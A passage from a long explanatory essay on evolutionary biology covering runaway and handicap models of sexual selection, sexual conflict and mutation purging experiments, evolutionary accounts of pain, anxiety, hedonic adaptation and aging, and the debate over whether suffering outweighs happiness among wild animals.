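Both changes are zero whenever *ȳ* = *c*(*z̄* − *θ*). This is the equation of a line, so the population can come to rest at any tail length if the females' preference balances the loss in survival. *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation* reports that Mark Kirkpatrick found a similar line in a different kind of genetic model.

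If chance pushes a population off the line, the bracket is no longer zero, and each generation multiplies it by 1 + ½(*B* − *cG*). When *B* is smaller than *cG*, the bracket shrinks and the population returns to the line, usually at a different point, but when *B* is larger, the bracket grows and the population runs away from the line.

For example, suppose *G* is 1, *c* is 0.1, tails are measured in centimeters, and chance raises the preference by 0.1. If *B* is 0.05, tails grow by 2 centimeters and then stop. If *B* is 0.2, they grow by about 10 centimeters in 50 generations and 130 centimeters in 100 generations. Real tails would not grow that long, because survival would eventually fall faster than the model assumes or the genetic variation would run out.

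The unstable case may be rare. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* tested Lande's condition for instability in simulations lasting 10,000 generations, and under one model of mate choice, the genetic values did not meet it in any run. But extravagant ornaments can evolve without instability, because chance can also move a population far along a stable line in small steps.

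Competition between males can also cause a runaway, without choosy females. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, modeled males that judge an opponent by a signal, such as horn size, and become less aggressive when the opponent's signal is larger than their own. Signal and body size can then increase together at a growing rate, because larger opponents are more dangerous and males benefit more from intimidating them. Unlike Fisher's process, this one requires the signal to be honest, meaning that males with larger signals tend to be larger.

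### Ornaments as signals of quality

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer certain ornaments because they make survival harder. A male who survives with a huge tail must be strong, so this handicap proves his quality. Zahavi later added that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable. Most biologists doubted the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if a stronger signal harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

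Suppose that each centimeter of tail brings a male one more chick, but that with a tail of *L* centimeters, a strong male loses 0.05*L*² chicks through lower survival and a weak male loses 0.1*L*². The strong male does best with 10 centimeters, which gain him 10 chicks and lose him 5. The weak male does best with 5 centimeters, which gain him 5 and lose him 2.5. If he grew a 10-centimeter tail, he would gain 10 and lose 10. Females can therefore use tail length to judge a male's strength, even though each male grows only the length that leaves him the most chicks.

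Penn and Számadó argue for this reason that Grafen's model contradicts Zahavi rather than vindicating him. Grafen's males invest efficiently, and waste doesn't keep them honest. Later models have also shown that honest signals need not handicap the sender. Signals stay honest when cheating brings no net benefit, which can also happen because high-quality males benefit more from the same signal. We therefore can't tell whether a peacock's train is an honest signal by measuring how much energy he uses on it.

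This criticism seems right, but investment that is efficient for each male can still cause large losses across all males. The number of chicks depends mostly on the females, so most of the extra chicks one male fathers would otherwise have been fathered by other males. If every tail in the example were half as long, females could still tell strong males from weak ones, and each male's loss would fall by three-quarters.

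The ornithologist Richard Prum defends a view closer to Fisher's, that much of animal beauty is arbitrary. *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes his proposal that biologists treat the Lande and Kirkpatrick models as the null hypothesis and assume that an ornament indicates nothing about quality until evidence shows otherwise. Prum is right that an ornament's extravagance is no evidence of its carrier's quality. But a lack of evidence for quality doesn't show that an ornament is arbitrary, especially if the signal is weak or few people have looked. The models' line of equilibria also typically shrinks to a single point if being choosy takes time or exposes females to predators, because selection then acts directly against the preference.

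The evidence that ornaments indicate good genes is mixed, and the answer probably differs from one ornament to another. Holland (2002), in *Sexual selection fails to promote adaptation to a new environment*, cites a study in which the sons of peacocks with more eyespots survived better, but the daughters did not. Penn and Számadó list many studies in which signals were easy to produce or often deceptive.

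### When one sex harms the other

A trait that wins matings can also reduce the number of young that females produce, sometimes because the same genes are good for males and bad for females. In broad-horned flour beetles, males fight with enlarged jaws. In *Natural selection increases female fitness*, Okada, Katsuki and colleagues (2021) exposed some populations to predators that attacked only males. The males evolved smaller jaws, and the females evolved higher reproductive success.

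In some species, males reproduce more by mating in ways that injure females. A male bedbug pierces the female's abdomen and injects sperm into her body cavity, which biologists call traumatic insemination. The wounds can become infected, and in experiments, females that mated at the usual rate died sooner than females that mated less often. Females have evolved an organ that reduces the damage at the spot where males usually pierce them.

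A male fruit fly's seminal fluid contains proteins that make a female lay eggs sooner and discourage her from mating again. Both effects help him compete with her other mates, but the fluid also shortens her life. The biologist William Rice used genetic techniques to stop females from evolving while males evolved for 41 generations. UC Santa Cruz reports that the males became far better at passing on their genes, while their mates died from increasingly toxic seminal fluid. In nature, females would also evolve resistance, which would hide much of the change.

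A male can father more offspring by harming their mother if she also mates with his rivals. Suppose a female with three ordinary mates lays 90 eggs and each male fathers 30. If one male has a mutation that makes his seminal fluid toxic to her but his sperm twice as successful as each rival's, she lays 10 fewer eggs and he fathers half of the 80, or 40. Once all three males have the mutation, she lays 60 eggs and each male fathers 20. If she had only one mate, a harmless male would father 90 and a toxic one 80, so selection would favor the harmless male.

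Brett Holland and Rice tested this prediction in an experiment published in 1999. They kept four lines of fruit flies for 47 generations, with 100 females contributing to each generation of each line. Each female lived in a vial with one randomly assigned male in two of the lines, and with three males in the other two. They then tested the males with females from outside the experiment, and the females with males from the original promiscuous population.

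Males from the monogamous lines courted less and did less harm, and females from those lines had become less resistant to harm. The monogamous lines also had a higher net reproductive rate, a measure that combines the females' egg-laying with the survival and speed of development of their young. Holland puts the difference at about 30 percent.

Critics suggested that the monogamous males were less harmful only because they had become smaller or more inbred. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally enforced monogamy*, replied that body size predicted only one of the seven significant results. They also calculated that the monogamous lines were at most 16 percent smaller than the others in effective population size, which determines how quickly inbreeding builds up. The inbreeding reply is persuasive because inbreeding should have made the monogamous lines less productive. The experiment's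 main weakness is that it had only two lines of each kind.

Later experiments support the result about harm. Yun, Rundle and Agrawal (2021) found that male fruit flies evolved to be less harmful without competition for mates. Males also evolved to be less harmful, even with competition, in an environment where females could avoid them more easily. Flies in a small vial may therefore suffer more harm than flies that can leave. *Evolution of mate-harm, longevity and behaviour in male fruit flies* reports that males evolved to be more or less harmful depending on the ratio of males to females, though it also cites studies that found no such change.

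The gain in productivity is less certain. *Female responses to experimental removal of sexual selection components in Drosophila melanogaster* reports an experiment on flies from the same original population, but this one let males compete and females choose before limiting each female to a single mating. Females from these monogamous lines laid fewer eggs, regardless of which males they mated with.

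### Purging harmful mutations

Sexual selection could also make a population more productive. If males with many harmful mutations are worse at fighting or courting, they father fewer young, and their mutations become rarer. The population still produces nearly as many young, because other males can fertilize the same eggs. Daughters then inherit fewer harmful mutations.

The best genetic evidence comes from *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* (Pointer, Nash and colleagues, 2026), a study of flour beetles kept for 156 generations. In three populations, each female had one male, and in three others, each female had five.

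Both groups had the same effective population size, 40. The researchers sequenced 84 beetles and found fewer harmful mutations in the populations with competition. The reduction was clearest for mutations that cut a protein short. Overall genetic diversity was the same in both groups.

An earlier team had mated brothers with sisters in families from these populations until many of the families died out. Families from populations with more harmful mutations died out sooner, and the mutations predicted extinction better than the mating system did. But only six populations were studied, and they were sequenced about 100 generations after the extinction test. Pointer and colleagues also caution that purging may work less well in large populations, where harmful recessive mutations are more often hidden by a working copy of the gene.

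Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* describes an experiment in which researchers irradiated dung beetles to cause mutations. After two generations with sexual selection, males were nearly as strong as unirradiated beetles and almost twice as strong as males from monogamous lines. Strength helps males win fights, though, so this is weaker evidence of a benefit to the population. *Sexual conflict drives micro- and macroevolution of sexual dimorphism in immunity* reports that polygamous lines of seed beetles were more productive than monogamous ones, the opposite of Holland and Rice's result.

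Several experiments found no benefit from sexual selection. Holland kept fruit flies at stressful temperatures for 36 generations, expecting sexual selection to help most when a population had a lot of adapting to do. The flies adapted well, but those with four males per female adapted no faster than those in pairs. *Adaptation to a bacterial pathogen in Drosophila melanogaster* found that sexual selection did not help flies adapt to a disease. *Lineages evolved under stronger sexual selection* lists further experiments in which sexual selection either had no effect on recovery from harmful mutations or slowed it.

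Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman (2019), in *Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness*, combined 459 measurements from 65 evolution experiments. On average, sexual selection improved traits related to fitness by about 0.24 standard deviations. The benefit was greater for females than for males, and greatest for females in stressful conditions. For direct measures of a population's success, such as extinction and the number of offspring, the average improvement was only 0.13, and under one of the two statistical methods it was not clearly different from zero. Immunity worsened by 0.42 standard deviations. Small studies with large benefits were more common than expected, which suggests that some studies with less favorable results went unpublished.

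The experiments therefore suggest a small average benefit, with large differences between studies. Most used insects or other small invertebrates, so they are weak evidence about peacocks or deer. Sexual selection can also remove harmful mutations from a population while males harm females, and which effect is larger may depend on how many harmful mutations the population has and how easily females can avoid males.

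### Whether sexual selection is wasteful

An ornament that makes a male easier for predators to catch reduces his chance of survival, but it doesn't reduce his fitness as long as the extra matings make up for the shorter life. According to Penn and Számadó, biologists have documented such survival losses less well than people often assume, so the claim that an ornament reduces survival needs evidence in each case.

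Male survival often has little effect on population growth. If a tenth of the peacocks die because of their trains and the rest can still fertilize every peahen, the number of chicks may not change. Injuries to females reduce growth much more, as does the killing of young by males seeking mates. But sexual selection can also raise growth by purging harmful mutations, so a population with costly ornaments may grow faster than one without them.

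Judging by wellbeing leads to yet another conclusion, because the males count as much as the females. A peacock that dies at four instead of eight loses half his life, even if his death has little effect on the next generation. When weaker males fail to mate, harmful mutations can be purged with little loss to the population, but those males may suffer injury and exhaustion. If later generations carry fewer harmful mutations as a result, they may be healthier. None of the experiments measured wellbeing, and it is uncertain whether fruit flies and beetles have any. If they do, females in Holland and Rice's monogamous lines probably benefited from gentler mates, and would have done so even if they had laid no more eggs.

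## Why selection favors pain, worry and aging

Pain and fear come from the animal's own nervous system, unlike most of the harms described so far, which come from something that works against the animal, such as a driver, a tumor, a rival or a mate. Genes for pain and fear can spread because they help the animal reproduce.

In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) report that genes account for about 40 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, so selection can change that sensitivity. People who feel too little pain neglect injuries, and those who feel too much lose time and energy to harmless ones. Selection favors the level of sensitivity that leads to the most descendants, and how pain feels affects selection only through what it makes a person do.

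### Life without pain

A few people have never felt pain, in some cases because of mutations in *SCN9A*, a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with the condition. At six months she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. Later she bit her tongue until it ulcerated. At four she broke a bone in her foot. It didn't seem to hurt, so doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and took weeks to x-ray the foot.

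Nesse and Schulkin explain that people who can't feel pain don't make the small movements that protect skin and joints from pressure. Their joints deform, and they tend to die early. Too little anxiety can be dangerous too. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are unusually slow to become anxious survive less well than average, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults.

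These cases show that an animal needs some warning that makes it protect itself, but they don't show that the warning has to hurt as much as it does. By the age of five, the British girl had learned not to bite her fingers because adults reasoned with her. A gazelle has nobody to check it for injuries, but careful medical attention can lengthen the lives of people with the condition, according to a 2024 case report by Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, also titled *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*.

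### The smoke-detector principle

Pain and fear often seem out of proportion to the danger. Randolph Nesse compares them to a smoke detector, which people keep even though it goes off when they burn toast, because missing a real fire would be much worse.

Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not certainly a lion. Suppose that running away uses 200 calories, that an attack does harm equivalent to losing 20,000, and that running always prevents the attack. If the chance of a lion is *p*, staying loses the impala an average of *p* × 20,000 calories. It should run when

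200 < *p* × 20,000, or *p* > 200/20,000 = 1%.

In general, an animal should respond when the chance of danger is greater than the loss from responding divided by the harm the response prevents. If running prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be 2 percent.

When the chance of a lion is exactly 1 percent, 99 flights in 100 are needless. The 100 flights use 20,000 calories, as much as the one attack would have taken, so running saves nothing on average. At any higher chance, running saves calories on average. When the chance is 2 percent, 98 flights in 100 are still needless, but all 100 together use half as many calories as the two attacks would have taken.

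Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses an example with the same 1 percent threshold and concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. That figure is right only for noises exactly at the threshold. If half of the noises that make the impala run carry a 1 percent chance of a lion and the other half a 50 percent chance, about 75 percent of its flights will be false alarms. An impala that could better tell lions from other animals would have fewer false alarms without being less safe.

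The formula does not include the impala's terror. If a mutation made fleeing twice as frightening without using more calories or changing what the impala did, the best threshold would still be 1 percent, and selection would not remove the mutation. Dawkins made the same point with his example of the tranquilized gazelle.

Nesse and Schulkin point out that doctors can often block pain safely, which suggests that much of it is unnecessary. This is weaker evidence that pain was unnecessary in the past, because a patient resting in bed needs it less than a hunter-gatherer with the same injury did. Even for patients, blocking pain or another defense can do harm. People with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster, and suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

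### Why contentment fades

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explain why selection might make good feelings fade even when the success that prompted them lasts. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing options, with limited range and precision.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 100, and she can't feel a difference of less than 5 points. Harvests range from 0 to 1,000 fruits. If the scale covers the whole range evenly, a valley with 430 fruits and one with 470 differ by only 4 points, so she can't tell them apart. If it covers only the harvests now within her reach, say 400 to 500, the valleys differ by 40 points. But if a good season then brings 600 to 700 fruits within reach, every option scores 100 and she again can't tell them apart. The scale has to move up to cover the new range, and 600 fruits,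 which would have scored 100 a year earlier, now score 0.

In Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft, the best happiness scale has only two levels. The forager is as happy as possible if her harvest reaches a benchmark, and as unhappy as possible if it doesn't. The benchmark is the harvest she could expect if she chose well. When her opportunities drift randomly from one period to the next, the benchmark is her previous harvest. If good and bad luck are also equally likely, she is happy half the time, however rich she becomes.

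A good season raises everyone's harvest, so comparing a farmer's harvest with her neighbors' helps separate good choices from good weather. The benchmark for her happiness becomes her previous harvest plus her neighbors' average gain since then. A neighbor who has just become rich therefore makes her less happy, but one who has always been rich does not.

The model produces an all-or-nothing scale only if it assumes that intense feelings use no extra resources. Otherwise, the curve is smoother. Rayo and Becker set out to explain habits and comparisons that economists already knew about, so reproducing them is limited evidence for the model. The prediction about neighbors who have long been rich is a better test, since earlier models did not usually include it.

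A forager who understood this might hold back today to keep tomorrow's benchmark low. Rayo and Becker cite psychologists who found that people tend to underestimate how much they will adapt. This mistake would keep people striving for successes that please them only briefly.

### How far people adapt

*Hedonic Capital* describes growing evidence that people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and his colleagues, 22 lottery winners rated their happiness at an average of 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, barely above the comparison group's 3.8. People paralyzed in accidents were clearly less happy, averaging about 3.0, so the study does not prove that people adapt to anything, though writers often cite it as proof. The researchers also had no ratings from before the events.

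Later studies followed the same people for years. Richard Lucas and his colleagues found that Germans who married were soon about as satisfied with life as before. Those who lost their jobs remained somewhat less satisfied on average, even after finding new ones, and people who became severely disabled had large and lasting declines in satisfaction. Rayo and Becker can explain slow adaptation with a benchmark that averages many past periods, but they cannot explain a loss that never fades.

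Some distress lasts because people won't give up the goal that causes it. Nesse (2002), in *Why is life so full of suffering?*, argues that people who abandoned difficult goals had fewer children. His clearest example is a parent who tries and fails to protect a child. The argument is plausible for parents, but Nesse offers no data for goals such as wealth and power, and he argues elsewhere that low mood is useful because it makes people stop wasting effort.

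### Why selection tolerates aging

In 1941 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that Huntington's disease is common for such a deadly inherited disorder because its symptoms usually begin in middle age, after most carriers have had their children. Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general formula. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, explain that the strength of selection on survival at age *x* is proportional to the reproduction still to come. In a population of constant size, this is

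*s*(*x*) = Σ *l*(*y*)*m*(*y*),

where the sum covers all ages *y* later than *x*, *l*(*y*) is the chance of surviving from birth to age *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the number of offspring at that age. Before the first age of reproduction *s* is 1, and after the last it is 0.

Selection weakens with age even in animals that don't age. Suppose that 80 percent of a species' members survive each year, whatever their age, and that they breed equally well every year from age one. Then 33 percent of a newborn's expected offspring come after age five, 11 percent after age ten and 1.2 percent after age twenty. A mutation that killed every carrier just after breeding at twenty would therefore reduce fitness by only 1.2 percent.

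Such a mutation can spread if it also helps the young. If it made newborns 3 percent more likely to survive to breeding age, its carriers' relative fitness would be 1.03 × 0.988, or about 1.018. If it killed carriers at age ten instead, their fitness would be 0.92 and the mutation would disappear.

Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, proposed that aging comes mainly from genes that help early in life but do harm later. Biologists call this mix of good and bad effects from one gene antagonistic pleiotropy. Williams imagined a gene that hardens growing bones but later hardens the arteries. Harmful mutations that act late in life can also become common by chance, without any early benefit, because selection hardly opposes them. Both processes can happen in the same species.

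Aging can speed up its own evolution, because when it leaves fewer animals alive at old ages, selection at those ages weakens further. But Williams stressed that selection also opposes aging directly. Once the artery-hardening gene was common, selection would favor other genes that reduced the damage, though less strongly as the remaining damage shrank.

Hamilton concluded that no conceivable organism could escape aging. Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection*, showed that this conclusion depends on how one describes the effects of mutations. Under other descriptions, the strength of selection can rise with age, so aging may not be inevitable for every possible species. The theory still has good experimental support, since biologists can speed up or slow aging in laboratory populations by changing how strongly selection acts at different ages.

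A gene like the one Williams imagined may improve a young animal's life as well as its fertility, but the harm it causes later, such as cancer in old age, reduces wellbeing much more than fitness.

### Evidence from human genes

Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, tested Williams's theory on 276,406 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They used 583 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to reproductive traits such as age at first birth. Of these, 123 also affected the chance of surviving to 76. The version that favored reproduction reduced survival in 98 cases and increased it in 25. In random sets of 583 other variants, the averages were 13 and 12.

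Long and Zhang also ranked people by their genetic tendency to have a first child early. Among the third with the strongest tendency, a 40-year-old had an 80.0 percent chance of reaching 76, compared with 83.9 percent among the third with the weakest. Similar differences appeared among people with the same number of children, so the gap wasn't due simply to having more children.

For 12 of the 98 variants with opposing effects, the version that favored reproduction was more common among people born in the late 1960s than among those born in the early 1940s. For 2 others, it was rarer. Only 6 of these 14 changes passed a further check for chance, but all 6 were increases.

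The UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population, and the study covered only people of European descent. Some variants may also act through social factors rather than directly on the body. Long and Zhang suggest that a variant that shortens education could lead people to have children earlier and die younger. Such a variant would still fit the theory, but it would do little to explain why other animals age.

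In *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by excluding variants linked to education, smoking or alcohol from their genetic analysis. Variants for a later first period or first birth were still associated with longer-lived parents, less frailty and a lower risk of several diseases, although a later first period slightly raised the risk of osteoporosis.

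More evidence appeared in 2026. *Genetic trade-offs in fertility and longevity explain the maintenance of disease-associated alleles* (Brigos-Barril, Vasallo and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a high genetic risk of a disease and found that, for most diseases, those who developed it had more children than those who didn't. *Testosterone's evolutionary trade-off* (CUNY SPH, 2026) reports a genetic study in which higher testosterone in men was associated with more children and a shorter life. *Genetic Trade-Off Between Early Development and Longevity Uncovered by Researchers* (Steigman, 2026) describes experimental evidence that the gene *vgll3* speeds up growth and early reproduction but raises the risk of cancer later.

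*Apolipoprotein-ε4 is associated with higher fecundity in a natural fertility population* reports that, among the Tsimane of Bolivia, women with a gene version that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease have more children. A version with a large fertility advantage should have spread to everyone, yet only about 20 percent of people carry this one. One possible explanation is that the advantage is large only when families are as big as they are among the Tsimane today, with about nine children per woman.

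### By-products, mismatch and untested stories

Some suffering does not even help genes spread. Injury makes the surrounding tissue more sensitive, which protects it while it heals. But if pain also increases sensitivity to pain, the two can keep increasing each other. Nesse and Schulkin suggest this as one cause of chronic pain, though they call part of the explanation speculative. Anxiety can sustain itself in a similar way. An animal that has had a few bad experiences may avoid the situations in which it would have learned that the danger was small.

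Modern life may add suffering that selection has not had time to reduce. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that sitting for long hours causes back pain, and that painkillers may sometimes prolong pain, as repeated doses of opioids did in rats after surgery. They say studies of hunter-gatherers would help test such ideas. Modern products can also exploit desires that once guided people well.

People can easily invent an evolutionary benefit for almost any feeling. The smoke-detector principle could seem to justify any amount of anxiety if one assumes a large enough danger, and Nesse admits that biologists have little data on how most defenses are regulated. To test the principle fairly, researchers would first measure what animals lose from false alarms and from missed dangers, then check whether the animals respond at the predicted threshold. The theory of aging has passed more demanding tests than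 the explanations of worry and fading happiness have.

Health often helps reproduction, just as the pleasure of eating does. Brigos-Barril and colleagues found that people with diseases that begin early in life had fewer children, so selection should work against those diseases. These examples don't show how pleasure and pain balance out over an animal's whole life.

People can also improve on what selection has left them. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 46.5 years in 1950 to 72.8 in 2019. Long and Zhang attribute changes like this mainly to people's surroundings and note that the genetic trend they found runs in the opposite direction.

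## How much suffering there is among wild animals

Most wild animals die young, before aging can affect them. A pair of fish may produce thousands of eggs, but in a stable population an average of only two offspring per pair survive to breed. Some philosophers and economists have concluded from this that nature contains more suffering than happiness.

### The argument from numbers

Suppose a pair lays 1,000 eggs over its lifetime, and two offspring survive to breed while 998 die early. That is 499 early deaths for each survivor. If all these deaths are equally bad, the good in each survivor's life must be 499 times as great as the bad in one early death for the total to break even. Many species would need a far higher ratio. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng lists the American lobster, which lays about 8,500 eggs at a time, and the common scallop, which lays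 about two million.

The figure of 499 is correct only if all 998 animals can feel something when they die. If 900 of them die before they can feel anything, only 98 early deaths count, and the ratio falls to 49. The amount of suffering also depends on how bad each early death is. A larva that a bigger fish swallows in a second may suffer very little, while one that starves may suffer for days.

Finally, the argument assumes that wellbeing can be added up across animals, so that one animal's pleasure makes up for another's pain. Many moral theories reject this. *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta 2010) points out that egalitarians, for example, would have reason to help animals with terrible lives even if happiness exceeded suffering overall.

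Horta believes suffering vastly exceeds happiness among wild animals. He argues that people who disagree tend to picture large adult animals such as tigers and elephants, but most animals are small and die before adulthood. His main example is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million adults each lay two million eggs, and that one egg in ten becomes a young fish. He gives the young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, or able to have good and bad experiences, and supposes that each suffers for ten seconds as it dies. On these assumptions, each breeding season causes an expected 200 billion seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years.

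This calculation leaves out the happiness of the adults. The 200 billion seconds of suffering come to about 2.3 days for each of the million adults. If adult cod also have only a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, each would need about 23 days a year of enjoyment as intense as the suffering of the dying young to balance it. A fish that lives all year might have that much, so Horta's figures don't show that suffering prevails. But if dying took three minutes instead of ten seconds, each adult would need more than 400 days of such enjoyment a year, which is more than a year contains. Whether suffering prevails depends on how long these deaths last and how much they hurt, and nobody has measured either.

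Horta's later article *The Problem of Evil in Nature* presents the excess of suffering as an unavoidable result of evolution where resources are scarce. Scarcity makes early deaths unavoidable, but it doesn't determine how bad they are. Animal Ethics' *Evolutionary reasons why suffering prevails in nature* more carefully calls an excess of suffering likely, and adds that suffering need not prevail in every species.

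### Which animals can feel

Behavior that looks deliberate can be automatic. Ng describes how a goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest. She will do the same with a beer bottle, and if someone takes the egg away halfway through, she continues the rolling motion without it. Ng warns against concluding that geese feel nothing, since people also do many things automatically. He suggests looking for flexible behavior as a sign of consciousness, because consciousness uses energy and would not benefit an animal whose responses were all fixed.

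Experiments on injury offer more direct evidence. In 2003 the biologist Lynne Sneddon injected acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and rubbed their lips on the gravel, and morphine reduced both behaviors. Javier Lopez-Luna and colleagues reported in 2017 that even five-day-old zebrafish swam less after exposure to dilute acid, and that painkillers in the water reduced the effect. Skeptics such as the neuroscientist Brian Key reply that fish lack a cortex, the part of the brain that human pain seems to depend on. This objection is serious only if no other structure can serve the same function. Birds, which most researchers consider sentient, also lack a layered cortex like ours.

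The evidence on insects is newer and more mixed. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the feeders held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more often when they held the sweeter water. A simple reflex would not adjust to the reward like this. However, observers have seen praying mantises keep eating or mating despite severe injuries, though the mantises could be suppressing pain rather than lacking it.

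In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which finds strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Whether insects are conscious greatly affects any estimate of total suffering, because there are so many of them. Michelle Graham, of the research organization Wild Animal Initiative, estimates that there are between 10 and 100 quadrillion ants alone, more than a million for every person.

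### Darwin's optimism and Ng's model

Darwin thought that happiness "decidedly prevails" among sentient beings, though he added that this would be very difficult to prove. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), which he wrote mostly in 1876, he reasoned that either pain or pleasure can lead an animal to what it needs. But long-lasting pain causes depression and makes an animal less active, while pleasure can continue without these effects. Selection should therefore have made pleasure the usual guide and pain a protection against sudden dangers. This is a good reason to doubt that healthy adults suffer most of the time. It is much less reassuring about a larva that dies within hours, because the larva has little time for everyday pleasures.

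Ng proposed a science called welfare biology, which studies living things with respect to their welfare, defined as enjoyment minus suffering. Its questions are which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how people could increase it. Ng argued that an animal that fails to mate probably experiences more suffering than enjoyment. This seems too broad, because most ants never reproduce, as Graham pointed out in a discussion of the subject, and a worker ant's lack of offspring doesn't indicate that she is miserable.

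Ng also had a mathematical argument. Suppose that selection rewards success with enjoyment and punishes failure with suffering. Both use up resources, and each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. For every animal that succeeds, *n* fail. If a success uses resources *C*ₑ and a failure uses *C*ₛ, the average animal's budget limits the total *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ. Selection favors the largest difference in feeling between success and failure that this budget allows, which requires

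*n* × *E′*(*C*ₑ) = *S′*(*C*ₛ),

where *E′* and *S′* are the extra enjoyment and suffering from one more unit of resources. When failure is common, suffering uses resources more often, so each failure receives less and hurts less. Ng concluded that the failures would still outweigh the successes because there are so many of them. He named this result the Buddhist Premise.

Twenty-four years later he helped to correct it. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the conclusion depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that the intensity of a feeling equals the resources spent on it raised to some power, and that eight animals fail for each one that succeeds. If one failure causes 1 unit of suffering, the totals are:

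| Power | Enjoyment from one success | Suffering from eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, as Ng had assumed, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the first. In general, suffering exceeds enjoyment if returns diminish so fast that even the square of the feeling grows more and more slowly. Groff and Ng know of no direct evidence on whether returns diminish that fast. They also tried a logarithmic curve, like the one that describes how people perceive differences in length, and found that either suffering or enjoyment could still be greater, and that a higher rate of failure could raise or lower average welfare.

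In a 2019 post, *How much do wild animals suffer*, Groff wrote that the new paper "does not show that enjoyment predominates." In his talk on the paper, he acknowledged that it also does not refute the argument from numbers, which never depended on the faulty proof.

### Whether selection dulls unavoidable suffering

The corrected model suggests a reply to the argument from numbers. If 99 of every 100 young die in one species and 50 of every 100 in another, each death should hurt less in the first species. Pain that can't prevent a death uses resources without any benefit, so selection should reduce it. Supporters of this idea, sometimes called the evening-out argument, infer that the most common deaths may be fairly mild.

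The argument is plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two. A damaged leg matters little to an insect that only has to mate before it dies. The argument is much less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but one that survives may need its flippers for more than fifty years, so it benefits from pain that makes it protect them. The survivors pass on this capacity for pain to all their hatchlings, including those that birds eat on the beach. A mutation that prevented pain only in the hatchlings that die young would not spread, for the same reason that Dawkins's tranquilizing gene would not spread among gazelles.

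Hunger and anxiety are a further problem for the model, which treats feelings as rewards and punishments from which an animal learns what to repeat and what to avoid. But hunger has to persist even if the animal has already learned from it and feels it every day, because an animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging. Anxiety likewise has to last as long as there are predators nearby. Groff and Ng concede that their model would be less informative if feelings mainly regulate mood or focus attention. How often animals face threats and opportunities would then matter, rather than how many of them fail.

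Some suffering may also persist because selection has no easy way to remove it. Discomfort can prompt an animal to scratch off a tick, but the animal can do nothing about a worm in its gut. A mutation that dulled the discomfort of worms might also dull useful pain. Graham similarly replied to Groff that evolution can only modify existing bodies. The human spine is poorly designed for walking upright, and feelings may be poorly designed for the same reason.

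Given these objections, the evening-out argument is weak for all but a few short-lived species. Frequent death is a poor reason to assume that hatchlings don't die in agony, though the objections don't show that they do.

### Daily life and what researchers have measured

The philosophers Browning and Veit argue in *Positive wild animal welfare* that most animals may have lives worth living. They question whether deaths in nature usually involve extreme suffering and whether daily life is as bad as pessimists suppose. Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* summarizes their reasons. Prey animals probably don't live in continuous fear, because constant stress would harm them. They also play, court, explore and raise young, and a hungry animal can enjoy both searching for food and eating it.

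The point about fear fits the smoke-detector principle, since an impala that flees from a dozen harmless noises can still graze peacefully for most of the day. But like Darwin's argument, it applies best to animals that live long enough to play and court. Browning and Veit can fairly say that nobody has shown the lives of animals that die soon after hatching to be bad on balance, but Horta can reply that nobody has shown they are good either. Browning and Veit accept that without better methods the debate is a "trading of intuitions," which can support either side.

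Biologists have good data for many species on how many eggs they lay and how many young survive. They can also measure stress hormones, physical condition and reactions to injury. *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed?* (2023) recommends combining behavior, experiments on motivation and physiological signs, such as levels of the hormone oxytocin, to judge the balance of good and bad in an animal's life. But many tests only rank options. If a hen consistently chooses straw over bare wire, she presumably prefers straw, but we can't tell from her choice whether her life is good overall.

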